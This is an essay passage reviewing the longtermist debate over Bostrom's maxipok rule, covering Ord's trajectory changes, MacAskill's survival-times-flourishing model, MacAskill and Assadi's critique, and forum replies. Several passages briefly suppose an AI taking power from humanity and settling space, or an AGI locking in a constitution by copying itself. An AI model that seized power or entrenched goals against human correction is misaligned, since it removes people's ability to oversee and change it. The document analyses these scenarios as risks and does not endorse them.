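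Suppose that people who would use resources well hold 30 percent of the wealth when those resources are divided, and that everyone else wastes their share. The future then achieves 30 percent of its potential. Before the division, moving another 1 percent of the wealth to the first group is worth 1 percent of that potential, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth only 0.3 percent.

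Beckstead conceded that he had no quantitative arguments and saw no clear way to develop them. He also apologized for not acknowledging that future people with good values would probably repair most flaws. The challenge could not be fully met, though, because any loss that is large compared with extinction is by definition an existential catastrophe. A permanent loss of 2 percent is too small to qualify, but out of 10¹⁶ lives it would be equivalent to losing 200 trillion.

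The demand for predictability was fairer, and Beckstead did not meet it. One participant in the thread cited Pontius Pilate, whose decision to crucify Jesus may have shaped two thousand years of history, but granted that nobody could have predicted those effects. Some social arrangements do last for thousands of years, though a billion years is hundreds of thousands of times longer. The geneticist David Reich has reported that caste groups in a single Indian village typically differ from each other genetically two to three times as much as northern Europeans differ from southern ones, because people have married within their own group for millennia.

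### Changing the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord offered a way to compare different kinds of change to humanity's future. He imagines a graph of the value humanity produces at each moment, from now until it ends. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and a change is worth whatever area it adds. This method works for any theory on which we can add up value over time. Ord does not discount later value.

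Let a be the value of a year now, z the value of a year at the end, m the average, and T the number of years, so the whole future is worth mT. Ord describes four idealized changes. An *advancement* makes everything happen d years sooner. A *speed-up* makes history run faster by a factor g. A *gain* adds a fixed amount b to the value of every year, as saving a species might. An *enhancement* raises the value of every year by the same proportion e.

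An advancement, for example, shifts the curve left by d years. This skips d years at today's level, a, and, if the end date is fixed, adds d years at the final level, z. The net effect is then (z − a)d, however long the future lasts.

The table applies his formulas to an invented future that lasts a million years. An average year in that future is worth 100 times as much as a year today, and a final year is worth 200 times as much. Humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the near term, and the end date is fixed. All values in the table are multiples of the value of one present year.

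| Change | Value added if humanity survives | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | (z − a)d = 199 | about 160 |
| Gain of 1% of today's yearly value | bT = 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Speed-up of 1% | (z − m)(1 − 1/g)T ≈ 990,000 | about 792,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | emT = 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Chance of survival raised from 80% to 81% | | 1,000,000 |

If faster progress also brings the end closer, perhaps because humanity destroys itself with a technology it would have invented anyway, the speed-up only removes a year at today's level. It then loses 990,000 units instead of adding them.

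Enhancements and risk reduction both multiply the entire expected value of the future. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent multiplies it by 81/80, or 1.0125, so permanently making the future 1.25 percent better would do as much good. This supports Beckstead's objection to step 5, because the mathematics gives no reason to favor survival over quality.

But Ord adds a condition that favors survival in practice. An improvement counts in full only if it would never have happened otherwise. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first to do so probably only made it happen sooner. The same may be true of most moral and political improvements. Averting an existential catastrophe meets the condition much more easily, because the loss is irreversible by definition. Ord thinks an enhancement is most likely to meet it shortly before lock-in,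 the point at which civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely to leave. Better values adopted then could last as long as civilization does.

### Survival multiplied by value

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that improving the future if we survive deserves about as much priority as survival itself. In this series of essays for the research organization Forethought, he divides the problem into two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

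Suppose S, the chance that we survive, is 80 percent, and F, the share of the future's potential value that we achieve if we survive, is 10 percent. MacAskill calls these figures close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain raises this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Achieving full value whenever we survive raises it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would do as much good as making survival certain.

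Making survival certain adds F(1 − S), and raising F to 1 adds S(1 − F). The first four rows below use combinations of S and F that MacAskill and Forethought consider. The last row, added here, shows what happens if survivors nearly always do well.

| S | F | Certain survival adds | Full value adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
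| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

If good civilizations converge on the best path, as Bostrom suggested, the last row applies and survival is the larger problem. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the value of F.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, counts a future as near-worthless only if its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. Bostrom's term "dismally flawed" could cover many more futures. Ord suggests in a footnote that a catastrophe might leave up to about a tenth of the future's value and still count as existential. If we measured that tenth against the best feasible future, a typical future in which humanity survives in MacAskill's example would be close to counting as an existential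 catastrophe, and maxipok would already recommend much of his work on flourishing.

On LessWrong, a commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* called it dangerous to assume that every surviving future is better than extinction. The model requires only that surviving futures be better on average. If they were worse on average, F would be negative and raising S would do harm.

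Forethought adds that the worlds we save may be worse than average. In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. On average, F is 10 percent and the risk is 20 percent. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that we live in the badly run world rises to 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02), or 95 percent, and the expected value of F falls to 1.9 percent. Preventing the catastrophe was therefore worth about a fifth of what the average F suggested. The size of the effect depends on the numbers chosen, but a world that nearly destroys itself plausibly has other things wrong with it too.

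### Why the larger problem may not come first

None of this shows where an extra dollar or researcher would do the most good. In the example with a ratio of 36, if a certain sum could remove either 1 percent of the risk to survival or 0.01 percent of the shortfall in value, reducing the risk would gain 0.0002 and reducing the shortfall would gain 0.000072. The money would therefore do nearly three times as much good if spent on survival, the smaller problem.

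Forethought thinks that flourishing gets 10 to 100 times less attention than survival but is also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, and that these differences roughly cancel out. People have strong selfish reasons to avoid catastrophe and hardly any to care how distant galaxies are used. A single company or foundation can also stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while good rules for space settlement or the rights of digital minds would need wide agreement. And if superintelligence arrives within a few years, a new field may not produce results in time. Forethought replies that work on AI takeover risk looked just as hopeless a decade earlier, before researchers found promising approaches and founded organizations to pursue them.

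These estimates do not fit Forethought's cautious conclusion very well. Forethought puts the scale of the flourishing problem at about 100 times that of survival. If differences in attention and difficulty cancel out, work on flourishing should be about 100 times as valuable, and even at the least favorable ends of both ranges it would be ten times as valuable. Yet Forethought concludes only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark", and MacAskill says he is not confident that it comes first because he is unsure how much anyone can do about it. That caution is reasonable, but it suggests that he doesn't fully trust the numbers.

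### The 2025 debate week

The EA Forum asked its readers about the same choice from 17 to 23 March 2025, a few months before MacAskill's essays appeared. Readers could mark how strongly they agreed or disagreed that the next unit of effort does more good by reducing the chance of our extinction than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive" (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*).

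The organizers defined "our" and "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. In the week's *Discussion Thread*, one participant reasoned that under this definition, an AI that killed every human might itself count as surviving intelligence. He therefore saw preventing an AI takeover as mostly a way to improve futures in which intelligence survives, and he disagreed with the statement. Another participant ignored the definition, treated such a takeover as extinction, and agreed fairly strongly. Both worried about AI but voted on opposite sides, so the vote tally is weak evidence of participants' priorities.

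The voters' reasons are more informative. Many who favored preventing extinction thought that better futures might matter more but doubted that anyone knew how to create them. Several also noted that people with very different moral views can agree on avoiding extinction, while attempts to improve the future may entrench one group's mistakes. One worried that such attempts could become a zero-sum contest, since capturing another 5 percent of the universe for utilitarian aims leaves 5 percent less for everyone else. The same objection applies to Beckstead's example of resource shares.

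On the other side, some voters thought the extinction of all intelligent life was very unlikely, and one put the chance at about 1 percent this century. Others feared that the future would contain more suffering than happiness, citing factory farming and the possible mistreatment of digital minds. If so, preventing extinction might do harm, while improving the future would still help.

At an online symposium during the week, participants again discussed whether improvements can last. One thought the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions would probably fade unless a lock-in was near. Another replied that lock-in this century was considerably more likely than extinction, but the first said his instinct was that extinction was at least as likely.

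## The 2026 case against maxipok and the replies

William MacAskill had previously made the case for better futures. In January 2026, he and Guive Assadi criticized Bostrom's rule directly in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They argue that even people who care above all about the long-term future should not follow maxipok, because many actions that leave existential risk unchanged could do as much good as reducing it.

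### Splitting an action's value in two

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future if we take it and avoid catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action adds PxKx − PbKb, which we can rewrite as

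(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The left term is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by changing the probability of catastrophe. The right term is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

The two can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, and that governments could form a strong world government to stop them. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. If the future is otherwise worth 1 and there are no other risks,

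existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

The world government lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04. Maxipok still recommends forming it, because a loss of 5 percent is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. With a loss of that size, the government would be worth forming only if it removed more than five percentage points of risk. The example stipulates that the loss will last forever and how large it will be, which are the things real governments would find hardest to know.

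To test the rule more generally, MacAskill and Assadi define it precisely as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90 percent of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88 percent.

This would hold if possible futures clustered very strongly around two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, whatever we do. They call this claim Dichotomy. It is a stricter version of the division that Bostrom described to Beckstead. Maxipok also needs two assumptions that they don't dispute: that we can change the probability of landing in the low cluster, and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two clusters.

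### Would survivors converge on the best future?

MacAskill and Assadi take Bostrom's idea of convergence to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 percent. They compare this to an object near a planet, which either escapes its gravity or gets pulled in.

Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care. If moral knowledge changes people's motives, the dictator could avoid learning it to keep the same goals. Even without a dictator, people might be wrong about what is good or put their own interests first, and earlier decisions might constrain them.

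Economics supplies a better argument for convergence. Suppose that people get quickly diminishing returns from spending on themselves but steady returns from spending on moral aims. For example, let someone's utility be

ln(x) + y/1,000,000,

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. This person hardly cares about morality, but once x reaches a million, another unit of selfish spending adds less than a unit of moral spending. With a billion units to spend, the person devotes 99.9 percent to moral aims. If future people are rich enough, only those with no moral concern at all will do otherwise.

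The argument shows where the money goes, but that money may fund bad aims. People might build endless temples to a favored god. Some selfish desires are also hard to satisfy, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as a hobby. One person who wants to be the richest person alive needs only limited wealth, but when many people want this, the wealth they seek has no limit.

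The two also posted a summary on the EA Forum, where a commenter thought that moral aims might converge after all. People who want to do whatever is right, and are unsure what that is, could pool their evidence and come to similar views. Pooling evidence would not produce agreement between people who care directly about different things, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. Theorems about agreement also usually assume that people have the same prior beliefs, which is doubtful in ethics.

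### Is there a ceiling on value?

Dichotomy might also hold if goodness has an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would come close to. In one such theory, the value of an outcome is f(total well-being), where f always rises but never passes a ceiling. If f is the hyperbolic tangent, 1.5 units of well-being give 91 percent of the maximum value, and doubling the well-being raises this only to 99.5 percent.

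Common sense gives this some support. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion very happy people, free and at peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. They can't think of any future so good that they would trade this utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. A ceiling also blocks arguments like Pascal's mugging, since the value of the promised reward can't keep rising.

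But the ceiling has to be low enough that most surviving futures come near it, yet high enough that the world isn't near it already, or there would be little left to gain by surviving. Under a ceiling, the value of helping someone today also depends on how much well-being exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilizations. If the universe already contains a great deal of well-being, anything we do changes the total so little that value rises almost in proportion to the well-being we add. Someone who believes in the ceiling should then act much like someone who doesn't.

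A worse problem is that there seems to be no corresponding limit on how bad suffering can be. A solar system full of beings in agony is terrible, and ten such systems seem about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If the common-sense utopia is worth nearly the maximum, filling all of them with agony would be over 10²² times as bad as that utopia is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that outcome would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, contrary to what maxipok assumes. This calculation has the form of Pascal's mugging, with a threat in place of a reward, so a theory that limits only how good outcomes can be avoids the problem for rewards but not for threats.

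One commenter doubted that the far future would contain many lives worse than death, because people who preferred to die could end their lives. He made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. His argument does not cover beings that lack that choice, such as today's farmed animals.

### Are the best uses of resources vastly better?

A third argument for Dichotomy, which doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling, rests on "valorium", meaning whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. For a hedonist, it might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is thousands of times better than anything else people are likely to make, a future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. In the paper's precise version, near-best uses of resources are on average more than a thousand times as efficient as the other likely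 uses that have positive value.

Even if nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, that is no reason to expect the likely ones to be worthless. Very few possible arrangements of matter are working cars, yet General Motors builds working cars.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky described the moments before an epileptic seizure in similar terms. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. Returns could also diminish within each kind of experience while the differences between kinds remain huge.

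MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten years implicitly denies that the best possible experience is over a thousand times better. But humans did not evolve to be happy. Within minutes, an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing, but it can't gain anything comparable that quickly, which may explain why terrible pain is easier to produce than great joy. Other minds might have joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, and this evidence seems too weak to justify confidence either way.

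### Divided resources and divided opinion

Even if valorium is vastly better than everything else, different groups may control different parts of space, and only some of them may produce it. The future could then achieve any share of its potential between zero and 100 percent, as in Beckstead's example of resource shares. Individuals may also divide their budgets between the best uses and others. A ceiling on value would weaken the objection, since a modest share of resources might be enough to get close to the ceiling, unless other groups used their resources to create suffering.

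A forum commenter replied that division could *support* Dichotomy. If there are very many groups, their differences average out, so surviving futures all have similar value and the main task is to avoid extinction before the groups separate. The averaging argument is right if the groups' choices are independent. If each group has a 30 percent chance of using its resources well, the share of resources used well has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points with ten equal groups, and less than half a point with ten thousand.

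But the commenter's conclusion depends on the average being hard to influence, and a predictable average can still be changed. If better values at the time of settlement raised each group's chance from 30 to 31 percent, the expected share would rise by one percentage point, however many groups there were. The groups would also have a common origin, and perhaps similar AI advisers, so their mistakes might not cancel out.

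MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that we should be unsure which of these pictures is right. If you give even odds to Dichotomy and to a view on which every level of value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, you should think there is a 40 percent chance that the future's value lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With that much probability in the middle, possible futures don't divide strongly into two clusters.

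They admit that this is too quick. If much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, those possibilities could dominate the calculation even if they are unlikely. Whether more is at stake depends on how we compare amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers don't agree on how to do that. We might assume that the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same in every theory, or that a stubbed toe is equally bad in every theory. None of the five methods they consider makes the best outcomes better if value has a reasonable ceiling than if it has none. Some methods do raise the stakes if valorium exists. But then a theory that makes valorium a hundred thousand times better than ordinary goods outweighs one that makes it a thousand times better, unless we think the more extreme theory is correspondingly less likely. By the same reasoning, a theory with a factor of ten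 billion outweighs both, and the expected value may have no finite limit.

### Which effects can last

Maxipok could also be defended without Dichotomy, by arguing that the effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in values all fade over astronomical time and only extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument would support a narrower rule, to maximize the chance that human-originating civilization survives. That rule would not support work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because an AI that replaced humanity would continue the civilization that humans began.

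They also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen. In one, a government could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, the AGI could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and check its current goals against the originals.

The other is space settlement. The distances between stars make attacks difficult, and defenders could hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources an attacker wants. A group that settled a star system might therefore hold it indefinitely, even against a much richer rival, and the first division of territory could become permanent.

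Shorter-lived events could decide who controls these mechanisms. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive during that time.

One commenter questioned how permanent an AI-enforced constitution would be. An AGI would keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change what its concepts mean and so change its goals in practice. Backups would preserve the original wording but might not settle how to apply it to unforeseen circumstances. The commenter also noted that rational agents sometimes act at random, which could create chances to escape given enough time.

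MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists work on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent. An event with a 1 percent risk of extinction easily qualifies, and the first laws on the rights of digital minds might too. Their suggestions include treaties that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and preventing any single country or company from controlling AGI.

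### Can a counterexample refute a rule of thumb?

The most searching replies came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written with both MacAskill and Ord. His comments are collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He called it a "type error" to say that maxipok is false, because Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt.

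Cotton-Barratt also doubted that he would have accepted the precise version of maxipok even when he broadly supported the original. The precise version is demanding. Suppose one project adds 10 units of value, all by reducing existential risk, and another adds 11, of which only 2 come from reducing risk. The precise version is false here, because the better project has only 20 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. Yet someone who followed Bostrom's rule would choose the project worth 10 and lose only 9 percent of the available value, which is a good result for a rule of thumb.

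The world-government case is different because following maxipok in that case does harm. One such case doesn't refute a rule of thumb, but a rule for the highest-stakes decisions would be unreliable if those decisions were often like this one. Whether they are is an empirical question, and it can't be answered from this example alone.

Cotton-Barratt thought that a weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough to guide many decisions. In this form, most things we could lock in that would predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. These would count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

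If lock-ins that destroy 95 percent of the future's value have a total probability of 9 percent, and ones that destroy half have a probability of 1 percent, then about 94 percent of the expected loss comes from the first kind, which maxipok covers. The rule could still misdirect effort if moderate lock-ins were much easier to prevent. Cotton-Barratt presented the weaker claim as an intuition, and the case for divided resources also counts against it.

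His remaining objection was that showing better actions exist does not tell anyone how to find them. In *Against Maxipok*, their summary of the paper, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that work on lock-in could be at least as important as preventing an AI takeover. But they don't show that following their suggestions would do more good than following maxipok. A reader of the summary complained that we don't even know how to reduce existential risk, since it is unclear whether to slow AI development or press on and try to solve alignment first. This is a difficulty for maxipok, but deciding which institutions should last for a billion years is at least as hard.

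Another commenter thought maxipok had a political advantage. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for choosing them. Abandoning maxipok could therefore encourage small groups to take drastic action on everyone's behalf. This danger is greatest when a group tries to choose the outcome of a lock-in. Rival governments could more easily agree to postpone one, because they can agree to leave distant galaxies unclaimed before they settle how to use them.

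### The shift away from extinction

In May 2026 the debate turned to what longtermists were already doing. Michelle Hutchinson's forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) describes a shift over the previous few years from extinction toward other dangers, especially that a few people could use AI to seize extreme power. Hutchinson, who considers herself a longtermist, found the change confusing.

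She saw some good reasons for it. AI systems had turned out to understand human intentions better than many had feared, which made extinction through misaligned AI seem less likely. AI was also advancing quickly, but gradually enough for ambitious people to see what was coming and plan to control it. And the US government seemed less respectful of the separation of powers than she would have hoped at such a time. But she suspected that social pressures had also played a part, because concentrated power worries many people who have no interest in the distant future.

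MacAskill replied with some evidence of the shift, a survey he had run in February at the Existential Security Summit. Respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, just above misaligned AI, with biological risks fifth and space governance ninth and last. MacAskill warned that only 16 people had answered and that they were probably not typical even of the attendees. He also estimated that, after adjusting for quality, these communities still gave AI safety 10 to 100 times as much money and labor as concentration of power, so some of the shift could be a correction of that imbalance.

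Hutchinson mainly doubted whether anything except extinction has predictable effects over trillions of years. The effects of most attempts to change the world fade within years or centuries. AI might make a dictator immortal, but new technology has often upset the balance of power. She was inclined to give non-extinction risks somewhat more weight than before, but worried that she was partly following fashion.

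Ben Millwood answered that, as in Thorstad's model, preventing extinction matters so much only if later risk stays low. People who expect this usually appeal to space settlement, but if that protects humanity from later disasters, it may also protect our ideas and social structures. He still thought it reasonable to believe that survival would last and other things would not. Vasco Grilo questioned whether permanence is enough, arguing that even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasted forever, a campaigner who helped to pass it might only have brought it forward by three to ten years.

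MacAskill gave an under 1 percent chance that some event by 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He gave an over 50 percent chance that an event would meaningfully affect its long-term value, though a lower chance for effects that anyone could predict. He thinks that if a pandemic killed every human, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable. He also thinks an AI that took power from humanity would almost certainly settle space itself, and that humans would probably survive the takeover because keeping some alive would take almost none of the AI's resources. Other commenters were less sure, and one asked whether he had considered mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

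The two percentages are not directly comparable, because an event that "meaningfully" affects the future may change its value only a little. A 50 percent chance of a 2 percent loss is as bad in expectation as a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The lower figure also leaves out existential catastrophes in which Earth-originating intelligence reaches other stars but creates nothing of value there. MacAskill's estimates are therefore stronger evidence against focusing on extinction than against maxipok.
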